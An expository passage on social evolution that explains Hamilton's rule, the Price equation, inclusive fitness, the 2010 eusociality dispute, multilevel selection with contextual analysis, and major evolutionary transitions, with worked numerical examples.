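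W. D. Hamilton turned this idea into a general theory in 1964. Suppose that a rare allele, H, makes a doe give up one fawn of her own so that her full sister can raise three more. Because H is rare, the doe has only one copy, and each of her fawns has an even chance of inheriting it. H therefore loses half a copy on average when she gives up a fawn. Her sister has an even chance of carrying H, since the parent who passed it to the doe had an even chance of passing it to the sister too. If the sister carries it, each of her extra fawns has an even chance of inheriting it. The three extra fawns therefore carry an average of 3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or three quarters of a copy. H gains a quarter of a copy overall, although the doe has fewer young.

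Hamilton's rule puts this in general form. Selection favours helping if

rb > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 1/2, so in the doe's case rb is 1.5 and c is 1. Help for a full sibling has to give more than twice what it costs, and help for a first cousin, whose r is 1/8, more than eight times.

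### What relatedness measures

Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's allele. People often describe it as the share of their genes that two relatives have in common, but two unrelated people have the same DNA letter at about 99.9 per cent of places, so by that definition strangers would be almost as closely related as identical twins. A doe who helps a random member of the herd adds fawns whose alleles are, on average, a fair sample of the herd's. These extra fawns leave the frequency of H unchanged, however common H is, but helping still reduces the doe's own reproduction.

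Suppose that H makes up 60 per cent of the copies at its place on the chromosome and that deer mate at random. In a doe with two copies of H, the frequency is 100 per cent, 40 points above the average. In her full sister, the expected frequency is 80 per cent, 20 points above the average. Relatedness, r, is the ratio of these differences, 20/40, which is again 1/2. Statistically, r is the slope of a regression of the recipient's genes on the helper's.

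Dawkins used an imaginary gene to show that family ties matter only because they make it likely that two animals share an allele. The gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. When two bearded strangers meet, their relatedness (r) is close to 1 for this gene and zero for nearly all the others. Giving up one offspring so that the stranger could have 1.5 more would therefore help spread the green-beard gene, but the same sacrifice for a full sister would not help spread an ordinary helping gene. Hamilton wrote in 1975 that kinship was just one way of getting the positive regression that altruism needs. He added that it made no difference whether altruists settled together because they were related or because they recognised each other.

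Whether an animal helps siblings or strangers with a green beard affects the other genes in its body. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 at almost every place on their chromosomes, so a sacrifice that benefits one gene in the doe benefits nearly all of them. Genes elsewhere in a bearded animal gain nothing when it helps bearded strangers. A mutation among them that stopped the helping but left the beard would spread, because its carriers would receive help without giving any. Leigh's parliament of genes would therefore tend to suppress a green beard, but not help for siblings.

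### The Price equation

Hamilton's first derivation assumed that each act of help had a fixed cost and benefit. In 1970 he found a more general one, using an equation that George Price had just published:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

In this equation, z is the value of a trait in an individual, w is the individual's number of offspring, and a bar marks a population average. The left side is the change in the average trait from parents to offspring, multiplied by the average number of offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It represents selection, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and the average of its offspring. E(wΔz) averages this difference over all parents, weighting each by its number of offspring,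 and represents change during transmission.

The trait values of an individual's offspring add up to w(z + Δz). Averaging over parents therefore gives w̄z̄′ = E(wz) + E(wΔz), where z̄′ is the offspring's average trait value. Subtracting w̄z̄ from both sides gives Price's equation.

The two asexual creatures from the argument about replicators show how it works. One had size 0.75 and left three young that averaged 0.85, and the other had size 1 and left four that averaged 0.9. The covariance is 0.0625 and the transmission term is −0.05. Dividing each by the average of 3.5 offspring gives the change in average size: selection raised it by about 0.018 and imperfect inheritance lowered it by about 0.014. Together they raised the average from 0.875 to 0.879.

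To get Hamilton's rule, let the trait be p, the share of an individual's own copies that are H, which is 0, 1/2 or 1 in a deer. With fair meiosis and no mutation, the transmission term is zero on average. (In mice with the t haplotype it would not be.) Now let q be the same share in the animal's social partner, and fit a linear regression of the number of offspring on both:

w = α − cp + bq + ε.

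The constant α is a baseline, and ε is whatever the line fails to fit. The regression method guarantees that ε is uncorrelated with p, so substituting this into Price's equation gives

w̄Δp̄ = −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q).

Var(p), the variance, measures how much individuals differ in p. The slope of q on p, Cov(p, q)/Var(p), is the relatedness r, so the right-hand side equals (rb − c)Var(p). As long as individuals differ in p, H becomes more common if and only if rb exceeds c.

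Every step after the assumption about transmission is algebra. Critics have called the Price equation a mathematical tautology and compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team should always score one more goal than its opponent. In *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, Frank (2012) believes he was the first to call the equation a mathematical tautology, and he did not mean it as a complaint. Much of mathematics consists of writing the same quantity in a more useful form.

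### What an organism appears to maximize

Hamilton also proposed a new measure of an individual's success, called inclusive fitness. It is the number of offspring an animal has, minus those due to help from its neighbours, plus the number its own help adds to others' offspring multiplied by its relatedness to them. Suppose both does would have raised two fawns without help. If the helper now raises one and gives her sister three more, her inclusive fitness is 1 + 3/2, or 2.5, compared with 2 if she had not helped.

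Dawkins defined inclusive fitness, "only half facetiously", as the property of an organism that "will appear to be maximized when what is really being maximized is gene survival". In the doe's case, helping passes on half a copy of H through her own fawn and three quarters of a copy through her sister's extra fawns, for a total of 1.25 copies, compared with one if she had not helped. Her inclusive fitness is twice the number of copies in both cases, so whatever raises one raises the other. Dawkins thought that calling the doe selfish for her inclusive fitness was correct but easy to misunderstand, and that calling the gene selfish was the simpler way to say the same thing.

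The green beard supports his preference for the gene, because the bearded animal spreads its gene while lowering its inclusive fitness as calculated from a family tree. Ordinary help for a sister does not favour either description, since it benefits the whole genome. Whether organisms maximize anything is a separate question.

The removal step in Hamilton's definition prevents double counting. The sister's three extra fawns are already included in the helper's total, so they must not be included in the sister's as well. Lutz Fromhage and Michael Jennions argue that this leaves out too much and propose a "folk inclusive fitness" that adds back the help an animal receives. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) reply that Hamilton meant to remove only the effects of neighbours who differ from the population average. Effects that everyone experiences, such as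 normal competition for space, stay in the calculation.

### Sex ratios and insect colonies

Some of the best evidence for the theory concerns competition between relatives, not help. In some fig wasps, wingless males mate inside the fig where they hatch. If only one mother laid eggs there, her sons compete with each other to fertilise her own daughters, so she does best with just enough sons to do the job. If many unrelated mothers share the fig, her sons compete mostly with other females' sons and are worth more to her. In the simplest model, with n mothers, selection favours a proportion of sons equal to

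(n − 1)/2n.

The predicted proportion of sons is 25 per cent when two mothers lay eggs in the same place, 40 per cent for five mothers and 45 per cent for ten. Inbreeding lowers these figures somewhat in real wasps. Researchers can test such predictions by comparing the sex ratios of broods, or of whole species, that differ in how much relatives compete.

Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011), in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*, report that inclusive fitness theory has explained up to 96 per cent of the variation in sex ratios in studies across species, and up to 66 per cent in studies within a species. They compare this with an average of 5.4 per cent for all studies in ecology and evolution. The comparison favours the theory because it sets the best results in one field against the average for a whole discipline, but 66 per cent is still remarkable for animal behaviour. Inclusive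 fitness may not deserve all the credit, however. According to Frank, Hamilton first worked out his sex ratios with genetic and game-theory models and interpreted them in terms of kinship afterwards. Frank later found a way to derive such results directly from the Price equation.

The theory's most famous claim about insects did not hold up. It was that sterile workers evolved so often in ants, bees and wasps because females are more closely related to their full sisters than to their own daughters. Males in this group hatch from unfertilised eggs, so a female is related by 3/4 to a full sister but by only 1/2 to a daughter. But termites have workers without this genetic system, and biologists later found workers in certain beetles, shrimps and mole rats that also lack it. About 70,000 known species of parasitic wasps and their relatives have the system but no workers. The argument also left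 out brothers, to whom a female is related by only 1/4. If she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 1/2, the same as to her own young.

A better-supported explanation is monogamy. If a mother mates with one male for life, her daughters are as closely related to their siblings as to their own offspring, so selection favors staying to help if it produces even slightly more young than leaving to breed. If each sibling has a different father, r falls to 1/4 and a helper must raise more than two siblings for each offspring she gives up. Abbot and colleagues say that colonies with sterile workers have evolved only in monogamous lineages.

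### The 2010 dispute

*The evolution of eusociality*, published in *Nature*, called for biologists to abandon inclusive fitness. The attack drew particular attention because, as Woodford (2019) notes in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, E. O. Wilson had been one of the theory's main supporters. Martin Nowak told The New York Times (2010) that inclusive fitness was "like an ancient epicycle" and that the world was simpler without it. Epicycles were extra circles that astronomers once added to their models of the planets.

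Nowak and colleagues argued that inclusive fitness requires selection to be weak, animals to interact in pairs, and the effects of their actions to add up. Many tasks in an insect colony need several workers at once, so the last two conditions often fail. Where the conditions hold, ordinary models of selection give the same answer, and Nowak and colleagues saw no reason to use a second method that covered fewer cases. They also proposed that the decisive step in the evolution of colonies was building a defensible nest near food, and that close relatedness inside colonies resulted from young staying at the nest rather than causing them to help.

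In a reply with 137 signatories, Abbot and colleagues denied that inclusive fitness theory needs any of these assumptions and called it as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself. They agreed that the two methods make the same predictions, but thought this was to be expected, since inclusive fitness theory rests on population genetics.

The argument over nests continued in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (2015), where Queller, Rong and Liao answered a comment by Nowak and Benjamin Allen. Nowak and Allen now seemed to be saying only that when relatedness is high everywhere, other factors decide which species evolve workers. Queller and colleagues pointed out that this follows from Hamilton's rule, which includes benefit (b) and cost (c) as well as relatedness (r). A safe nest raises the benefit of staying, so the nest and relatedness can both be part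 of the explanation.

Critics claim that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", while its defenders claim that it always does. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish three versions of the rule. The general version, which comes from the regression above, is always true. The approximate version assumes that selection is weak. The special version needs further restrictive assumptions, such as effects that simply add up. Much of the argument came from one side attacking the special version while the other defended the general one.

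### Why a rule that always holds may predict little

In a hypothetical population, asexual animals interact in pairs with a relatedness of 1/4. A helper has one fewer offspring and its partner has one more. If both help, each gains a further two, perhaps because two animals can defend a burrow that one cannot. Helpers meet other helpers more often as they become common, so an allele for helping spreads once its frequency passes one sixth. Someone who ignored the bonus for helping together would compare 1/4 with 1 and wrongly conclude that helping can never spread.

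The general version gives the right answer at every frequency. But a straight-line regression has no separate term for the bonus, so it adds part of the bonus to b and subtracts part from c. These parts grow as helpers become more common.

| Frequency of the helping allele | b | c | rb | What the allele does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 | 0.48 | 0.38 | declines |
| 16.7% | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | stays level |
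| 50% | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | spreads |
| 90% | 2.48 | −0.48 | 0.62 | spreads |

The animals behave the same way in every row, yet the "cost" of helping falls to zero and then becomes negative. A biologist who measured b and c when 10 per cent of the animals helped, and assumed they would stay the same, would predict that helping also declines at 50 per cent, where it actually spreads. To get the right values at 50 per cent, the biologist would have to know how many offspring each type leaves at that frequency, which already shows which type is spreading. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, makes this point about the regression method in general. Like the average fitness of 0.911 in the sickle-cell case, the b and c in the table accurately describe one generation but don't reliably predict the next.

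This also undermines some field tests. Van Veelen describes studies in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (2018) in which researchers take an existing behaviour, estimate its costs and benefits by regression, estimate relatedness, and check whether rb exceeds c. He argues that this does not test any version of the rule. No population could violate the rule when costs and benefits are defined by regression, so an apparent violation would only show that the behaviour was declining or that the estimates were wrong.

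The approximate version is more useful because it can yield testable predictions. Wild and West apply it to asexual animals whose young either stay in their birth group or risk dying on the way to another. A young animal that leaves frees a place at home for a relative. If nearly all the young stay, selection favours leaving when relatedness within the group exceeds the chance of dying on the journey. When groups exchange few members, the animals within each group become closely related, so the model predicts that some young should leave even when the journey is very dangerous.

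Van Veelen (2025) goes further in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, arguing that Hamilton's rule is only one of many general rules. A shorter rule leaves the partner out of the regression and relates an animal's offspring only to its own alleles. For the doe and her sister, the slope would be −1 + 3/2, or 0.5, which is positive, so this rule also correctly predicts that H will spread. But it makes helping seem to increase the helper's own reproduction, when helping actually reduces it. Biologists prefer Hamilton's rule because it separates what the doe loses from what her sister gains.

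By the same reasoning, Hamilton's rule is too short for the animals with the burrow. David Queller had suggested a rule with an extra term for such cases in 1985. With p as the frequency of helpers, it becomes

(1/4 × 1) + (1/4 + 3p/4) × 2 > 1.

The bonus of 2 now has its own measure of relatedness, which rises as helpers become common, while the costs and benefits stay at 1, 1 and 2. A biologist who estimated them when 10 per cent of individuals were helpers could correctly predict what happens when 50 per cent are. Van Veelen's framework generates rules of this kind for any pattern of effects, and he recommends choosing among them by ordinary statistical methods. He therefore thinks biologists should stop asking whether Hamilton's rule holds and find out which rule describes each behaviour.

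This seems the right way to settle the argument about generality, though it may be hard to carry out. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that researchers seldom manage to estimate even the three quantities in the original rule. Instead, they usually test whether animals help more where relatedness is higher, which tests Hamilton's main idea but doesn't show whether the effects of helping are additive. In his reply, van Veelen agreed that more relatedness should bring more cooperation in a large set of circumstances, but thought biologists who tested only this were being "a bit unambitious".

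## Selection between groups

Hamilton's rule explains why a doe might give up a fawn for her sister. Before Hamilton, many biologists thought that animals made sacrifices for the good of their group. Wynne-Edwards defended this view most fully in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962). He argued that animals breed more slowly than they could so that the group does not exhaust its food, and that birds gather in large flocks partly to judge how crowded they are. In his view, groups that bred without restraint had starved and died out, and restrained groups had replaced them.

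The weak point of this argument is that one bird in a restrained flock can lay more eggs than the rest. Her chicks eat food that the others have saved. If her habit is heritable, birds like her will become more common in the flock every generation. Restraint can last only if flocks of unrestrained birds shrink or die out faster than such birds spread within flocks. Maynard Smith concluded that this required small groups, little migration between them, and the rapid extinction of any group that a selfish allele had entered. He and Williams doubted that these conditions were common in nature.

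In *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, Williams attacked the reasoning as well as the conclusion. A herd of fast deer loses few animals to wolves, but its low losses are only the sum of its members' escapes. Williams called this a herd of fleet deer, as opposed to a fleet herd of deer. He argued similarly that earthworms improve the soil, but their guts evolved to feed the worms. Sober and Wilson, who defend group selection, derive from his examples what they call Williams' Principle in *Adaptation and Natural Selection revisited*. It holds that a group can have an adaptation only if there has been selection between groups. *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* credits Williams with making biologists appreciate that adaptations above the level of the individual need special conditions.

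Williams added, as a rule of parsimony, that biologists should explain adaptations by selection among alternative alleles in a population, which he considered the simplest form of selection, "unless the evidence clearly shows that the theory does not suffice". Lloyd has objected, and repeats in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that biologists who follow this rule may never collect the evidence that could overturn it.

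Lloyd's example is the myxoma virus, which Australians released to kill rabbits. After some years the rabbits had become resistant and the virus less deadly. Lewontin and others attributed the milder virus to group selection, treating the viruses inside one rabbit as a group. A group that killed its rabbit quickly had less time to spread to another. Other biologists thought selection among individual viruses was enough to explain the change, and both kinds of model predicted a milder virus. To choose between them, researchers needed to know whether a rabbit usually caught one strain or a mixture, and nobody had found out. Lloyd wrote that researchers have to produce this sort of evidence themselves.

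Williams reviewed her book in 1990 and wrote that her analysis of the case made "more sense than any other I have seen". He accepted that a group can be an interactor without having any adaptation of its own, but he did not concede that Wynne-Edwards had been right about restraint. In 1992 he used this distinction between interactors and adaptations to discuss selection among lineages and species. His rule of parsimony is still good advice for deciding what a trait that benefits a group is for, but it is poor advice about what to measure.

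### Two groups of ten

Suppose a population consists of two groups of ten animals. The animals reproduce without mating and have young of their own type. Group A has eight altruists and group B has two. An animal's fitness is 1 plus the fraction of altruists in its group, and altruists lose 0.2 by helping.

| | Altruists | Fitness of an altruist | Fitness of a selfish animal | Total young | Altruists among the young |
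|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 of 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 16.4 | 12.8 (78%) |
| Group B | 2 of 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 11.6 | 2.0 (17%) |
| Both | 10 of 20 | | | 28.0 | 14.8 (52.9%) |

Altruists become less common in both groups, falling from 80 to 78 per cent in A and from 20 to 17 per cent in B. But their share of the whole population rises from 50 to 52.9 per cent. Eight of the ten altruists live in group A, where everyone does well, so altruists leave 1.48 young on average and selfish animals 1.32. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

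In 1972 George Price showed how to divide such a change between two levels, by applying his equation to groups instead of individuals. Let P be the fraction of altruists in a group, W the average fitness of its members, and p̄ the fraction of altruists in the whole population. If the groups start at the same size, then

w̄Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E(WΔP).

The covariance is positive if groups with more altruists leave more young. P is 0.3 above its average in group A and 0.3 below it in group B. W is 1.64 in A and 1.16 in B, which are 0.24 above and 0.24 below its average of 1.4. The covariance is therefore 0.3 × 0.24, or 0.072. The last term, which stood for imperfect inheritance in the equation for individuals, here stands for the change within each group caused by selection among its members. It is −0.032 for both groups. Dividing both terms by the average fitness of 1.4 gives +0.051 for selection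 between groups and −0.023 for selection within them. Together they make the rise of 0.029, allowing for rounding.

Frank treats selection within groups as a bias in how groups pass on their character. This bias grows with the number of rounds of selection within groups for each round between them. The example shows this effect if A and B never mix and can grow without limit. The altruists' share of the population reaches about 60 per cent after five generations because A outgrows B, then falls towards zero because selfish animals keep increasing their share of both groups.

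Altruism therefore lasts only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups, and chance alone does not renew them enough. Suppose that the animals in a large population mixed and formed new groups of ten at random, and that half of them were altruists. Some groups would still have more altruists than others, but the term for selection between groups would be only 0.020, compared with 0.072 in the example. The term for selection within groups would be −0.045, so altruism would decline. Many of the models that made group selection look weak assumed that migrants mix completely before they settle.

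Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2018), in *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration*, modelled groups that are neither completely isolated nor completely mixed. Groups with higher average fitness are more likely to found the groups of the next generation, and fitter members of a founding group are more likely to be parents. A proportion of the young then moves to other groups at random. An altruistic allele can spread if this proportion is low enough. For groups of ten with the costs and benefits of the example, scaled down until selection is weak, the limit is about 25 per cent per generation, which is considerably more than "little migration" suggests.

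### The same total from Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer for the two groups. The benefit b is 1, because fitness rises by 1 as the fraction of altruists in the group goes from zero to one, and the cost c is 0.2. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68 per cent altruists and the average selfish animal in one that is 32 per cent altruists. Relatedness r is the difference, 0.36, so rb − c is 0.16. Multiplying by the variance among individuals, 0.25, and dividing by the average fitness, 1.4, gives 0.029 again.

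This calculation counts an altruist among the animals it helps, but an equivalent one leaves the altruist out. Each altruist adds 0.1 to the fitness of everyone in its group, including itself, so its net loss of fitness is 0.1 and its nine companions gain 0.9 between them. Its relatedness to those nine is 0.289, and 0.289 × 0.9 − 0.1 is also 0.16. In groups formed at random from a large population, relatedness would be 0.1 by the first method and zero by the second. Biologists who report a relatedness therefore need to say whether the recipients include the altruist.

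Hamilton recognised that the altruists need not belong to one family. Sober and Wilson accept that inclusive fitness and the two-level Price equation are equivalent, provided that r means a correlation between interacting animals. Altruism then has the higher inclusive fitness exactly when selection between groups is stronger than selection within them.

Fig wasps, one of the successes of inclusive fitness theory, can also illustrate selection between groups. Suppose two mothers each lay 12 eggs in the same fig. A mother scores one point for every daughter that leaves the fig and one for every female that leaves after mating with one of her sons. If both mothers have three sons and nine daughters, 18 females leave and each mother scores 18. If one mother has six sons and six daughters instead, only 15 females leave, and she scores 16 while the other mother scores 14. A mother with extra sons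 therefore outscores the other mother in her fig, but scores lower than mothers in figs where both have few sons. Biologists can attribute the shortage of sons either to competition between brothers or to selection between figs.

In 2007, Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner concluded from such cases that kin selection could also explain every model and real example explained by the newer theories of group selection. They and their allies prefer kin selection because they find it easier to use and less likely to mislead. Lloyd and the geneticists Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight reject the equivalence, or at least how others use it. Lloyd complains that philosophers often support it by citing a 1994 paper by Lee Dugatkin and Hudson Reeve, which compared the allele frequencies that the models predict. Two models can predict the same frequencies and still describe different population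 structures and causes.

The disagreement is partly about which models people have in mind. The equality in the worked example is algebra, so it would hold for any numbers. But predicting the next ten generations requires assumptions about how groups form and how genes affect each other, and the two schools make different assumptions. Gardner and John Welch wrote in 2011 that leaving out interactions between genes could make the gene's-eye account of evolutionary change "potentially quite inaccurate". They left the interactions out anyway, because they wanted a theory of what adaptations are for. Wade and Goodnight want to know how fast a population will change and in what direction, and these interactions are often their main subject.

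Wade also thinks that biologists often misunderstand Hamilton's rule on one point. He calls it a fallacy that cheats, which take help and give none, are a constant threat to any population of altruists. If relatedness, benefits and costs stay the same as altruists become common, a selfish mutant can spread only when rb is less than c, the opposite of the condition that let altruism spread. The mutant does better than its neighbours, but its descendants collect in groups that do badly. Wade's argument seems right as long as r stays high. In the example, random mixing would lower r from 0.36 to 0.1, and selfish animals would then spread.

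### Where the statistical methods disagree

The two-level Price equation can attribute change to selection between groups even when groups have no effect on fitness. Suppose that, among Williams's deer, one herd of ten has eight fast deer and another herd of ten has two, and that fast deer leave 1.2 fawns and slow deer 1.0 whichever herd they are in. The share of fast deer rises from 50 to 54.5 per cent. Because the herd with more fast deer also leaves more fawns, the equation assigns 1.6 of the 4.5 percentage points to selection between groups. Yet one could predict the whole change without knowing that there were two herds. Sober raised this problem in 1984.

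Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, compares the Price equation with a method that Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth took from the social sciences in 1987. Contextual analysis treats the character of the group as a fact about each of its members. A deer has its own speed, z, and also belongs to a herd with a certain proportion of fast deer, Z. The method then fits a regression of fitness on both:

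w = α + β₁z + β₂Z + ε.

β₂ is how much fitness would differ between two equally fast deer in herds that differed by one unit of Z. It is zero for the two herds, so contextual analysis finds no group selection. In general, the method splits the change into β₁Var(z) for individual selection and β₂Var(Z) for group selection. If w is the number of young, both terms are divided by average fitness.

For the altruists, β₁ is −0.2 and β₂ is 1. Contextual analysis therefore assigns −0.036 to individual selection and +0.064 to group selection, whereas the Price equation assigns −0.023 and +0.051. They differ because the altruists' costs fall mostly on group A and reduce its output. The Price equation subtracts that reduction from group A's advantage, while contextual analysis counts all costs as individual selection. The two terms in contextual analysis are the same as those in Hamilton's rule, with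 −c and b as the regression slopes.

The methods also disagree about soft selection, in which every group leaves the same number of young and the members compete for shares. Okasha gives an example with 50 animals in five groups of ten. The groups have one, two, five, eight and nine small animals, and the rest are large. Every group leaves 20 young, perhaps because each has a fixed supply of food, and large animals take more of it. Small animals leave no young in the two groups where they are rarest, but about 1.6 each in the group where they are most common. Overall, their share of the population falls from 50 to 29 per cent.

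| Case | Method | Within groups or individual | Between groups or group | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists | Price equation | −0.023 | +0.051 | +0.029 |
| Altruists | Contextual analysis | −0.036 | +0.064 | +0.029 |
| Fast deer | Price equation | +0.029 | +0.016 | +0.045 |
| Fast deer | Contextual analysis | +0.045 | 0 | +0.045 |
| Small animals | Price equation | −0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
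| Small animals | Contextual analysis | −0.35 | +0.14 | −0.21 |

Under the Price equation, there is no group selection on the small animals, because all the groups are equally successful. Under contextual analysis, there is some, because any animal, large or small, does better in a group with more small members. Both results seem odd, since the first leaves out the effect of other group members on how many young an animal has, and the second implies selection between equally successful groups.

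Sober and Wilson try to save the Price equation by defining groups more strictly. They define an animal's group, with respect to a trait, as the animals whose trait affects its fitness. In the deer example, a deer's speed does not affect the fitness of the rest of its herd, so there are no groups with respect to speed and no group selection. This solves the problem for the deer but not for the small animals, which do affect each other. Okasha prefers contextual analysis on balance, though he doesn't think the arguments are conclusive. He adds that the reason for defining groups by effects on fitness is also a reason to look for those effects directly, as contextual analysis does.

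Okasha explains the oddity of soft selection by distinguishing two meanings of a group's fitness. It can mean the average number of young that the group's members leave, as it does in all three cases, or the number of new groups that the group leaves. Selection in the second sense, which includes species selection, does require some groups to leave more new groups than others. A geographic range belongs to a species and not to any single snail, so palaeontologists who study fossil snails can ask whether species with wide ranges last longer or give rise to more new species. Elisabeth Vrba and others at first insisted that a species must also have an adaptation of its own to count as a unit of selection. Most researchers have since dropped that requirement, as Williams did for groups.

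Other philosophers have refined the comparison between the Price equation and contextual analysis, but the disagreement remains. Earnshaw (2015), in *Group selection and contextual analysis*, holds that the Price equation is suitable when a group's fitness is the number of new groups it produces, and contextual analysis when it is the number of offspring its members produce. He accepts that in some cases there is no definite answer to how much of a change was due to group selection. Thies and Watson (2019), in *Identifying causes of social evolution*, call the two methods inconsistent. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the terms of the Price equation represent causes only with added assumptions about what causes what.

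This last point seems the most important. Any total can be divided in many ways, and we can't work out from algebra alone which division follows the causes. We know the answer in the deer example because herds are assumed to make no difference. A field biologist would have to find out, ideally by moving deer of the same speed between herds and counting their fawns. If the counts differed between herds, the herd would affect the deer's fitness, whatever we called the process.

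### Beetles and hens

Experimenters can impose selection between groups and see whether it has an effect. In the 1970s, Wade kept flour beetles in many small laboratory populations. In one set, he let only the populations with the most beetles found the next round, and in another, only those with the fewest. After nine rounds, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

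Flour beetles eat each other's eggs and young. A cannibal gets a meal and removes a competitor, but a population of cannibals stays small, so selection for large populations probably had to overcome selection for cannibalism within them. Populations that Wade left without selection between groups also shrank, so choosing the largest populations may have done more to prevent a decline than to raise numbers. Even so, the experiment contradicted the expectation that selection between groups would be too weak to have much effect. Later experiments selected among whole communities, producing small aquatic ecosystems with a particular acidity and soils that supported more plant growth.

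William Muir's work on hens had a commercial purpose. Breeders had long chosen the hens that laid the most eggs, but further gains had shrunk to around 1 per cent at best. Hens in shared cages fought, and so many died that farmers trimmed their beaks. Muir selected whole cages of hens instead of the best individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the hens became gentler and that egg production rose by as much as 60 per cent in six generations.

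A hen's genes affect how many eggs she and her cagemates lay. Geneticists call such effects on others indirect genetic effects. Suppose an allele makes a hen lay ten more eggs a year by driving her eight cagemates off the food, and each of them lays two fewer. A breeder who picks the best layers will favour this allele, even though it reduces the cage's total by six eggs, while one who picks the best cages will tend to remove it. Selection between cages can therefore use heritable differences that individual selection misses or changes in the wrong direction. In the encyclopedia, Lloyd gives these effects as the main reason group selection experiments work so well.

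Muir's experiment with hens is also consistent with kin selection. He housed hens with the same father together, so cagemates were related and the cages differed more from one another than random groups would have. A supporter of kin selection can say that Muir raised relatedness within cages and got more cooperation. A supporter of group selection can reply that he also let a hen breed only if her cage did well, so she gained nothing by bullying her cagemates. Both descriptions fit, but the second is closer to the instructions one would give a breeder.

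Experiments in which people choose the groups can't show how often groups compete in nature, so biologists have applied contextual analysis to wild plants, ants and water striders, among others. Goodnight concludes from such studies that selection at several levels is much more common than most biologists expected. This conclusion depends partly on the method, because contextual analysis counts it as group selection whenever an organism's groupmates affect its fitness, even under soft selection, where the Price equation would show none. The field studies are good evidence that groups are often interactors, but they do not show that groups have adaptations.

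### Whose adaptation altruism is

Sober and Wilson would call altruism a group adaptation if it spread through a population until every animal had it. They test this by comparing the outcome with what selection at each level would have produced by itself. In the two groups of ten, selection between groups alone would lead to a population of altruists, because a group's output rises with its fraction of altruists, while selection within groups alone would leave no altruists. If the population ends up near one of these extremes, the adaptation belongs to the corresponding level, and if it settles near the middle, the result is a compromise. Group selection can occur without producing a group adaptation, since selection within groups may overwhelm it and leave every animal selfish.

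Gardner and Alan Grafen proposed a different test in 2009, asking what individuals and groups appear designed to maximise. They concluded that individuals always appear designed to maximise inclusive fitness, however strong selection between groups may be. But they count a group as adapted only if selection among its members is absent or nearly so, as when all the members are clones or something prevents them from competing.

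Sober and Wilson object that on this account altruism can be an individual adaptation even if individual selection never favoured it. They imagine a population in which every group consists entirely of altruists or entirely of selfish animals. No animal does better than others in its group, so all the selection is between groups, and altruism takes over. Gardner and Grafen's test counts altruism here as a group adaptation, which Sober and Wilson accept, but also as an individual adaptation, because altruists have the higher inclusive fitness. This violates Williams' Principle. It also means that "individual adaptation" applies to everything selection favours, just as Dawkins's "selfish" does for genes.

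Gardner and Grafen have a reason for treating individuals differently from groups. An altruist helps with its own muscles and nerves, and inclusive fitness describes which of its possible actions selection will favour. A group of ten often does nothing beyond what its members do separately. But this argument concerns what performs the behaviour, and Williams asked what kind of selection had built it. Sober and Wilson's test is better suited to his question, although it deals only with how common a trait becomes. A population can go from half altruists to all altruists without any group acquiring a new design, much as peppered moths grew darker without acquiring a new kind of wing.

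Lloyd's engineering sense of "adaptation" therefore sets a higher standard than Sober and Wilson's test. A group meets it only if selection has built up a new arrangement among its members, such as the division of labour in a honeybee colony. Such colonies usually also limit competition among their members, which brings them close to being individuals themselves. Muir's cages partly resembled such colonies. Either all the hens in a cage bred or none did, but Muir himself prevented them from competing, and even gentle hens did not divide labour among themselves.

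## How new units of selection arise

A deer is itself a group of trillions of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone. The mitochondria that supply those cells with energy descend from free-living bacteria, and the deer's chromosomes are groups of genes that probably once replicated separately. A model of selection within and between groups starts with the members and groups already in place. It can show what happens to altruists in two groups of ten, but it can't explain why there are cells, deer and bee colonies for selection to act on.

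Griesemer defines reproducers as entities that pass on material from which their offspring develop. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that classifying entities by their roles in selection may be adequate when the levels are fixed, but not for explaining how a new level evolved, which he thinks calls for a different kind of theory.

### Major transitions

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry wrote a book on this question in 1995. Their examples of major transitions include the origins of chromosomes, cells with nuclei, multicellular organisms and animal societies. In each case, entities that could once replicate independently came to replicate only as parts of a larger whole. For example, a deer's liver cell cannot found a population by itself the way a yeast cell can.

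They asked why selection among the parts had not broken up the whole. Frank shows how parts can do damage with the example of yeast mitochondria that have shortened genomes. These genomes replicate faster than complete ones and can take over inside a cell even though they make it less fit. Suppose that short genomes start at 1 per cent and have a 10 per cent advantage in each round of copying. They make up 2.6 per cent after ten rounds and 54 per cent after 50. As with altruists in groups, the danger grows with the number of rounds of selection within the whole for each round of selection between wholes.

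Following Williams and Dawkins, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry committed themselves to explaining every transition by an immediate advantage to individual replicators. This excludes explanations that rely on foresight. For example, the eyes and legs of later animals can't explain why the first cells stayed together, because those cells gained nothing from them. But the commitment leaves open the level at which selection took place because, as Okasha points out in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selection at any level can be described from the gene's point of view. A gene for sticking together, for instance, might have spread because clusters of cells survived better than single cells.

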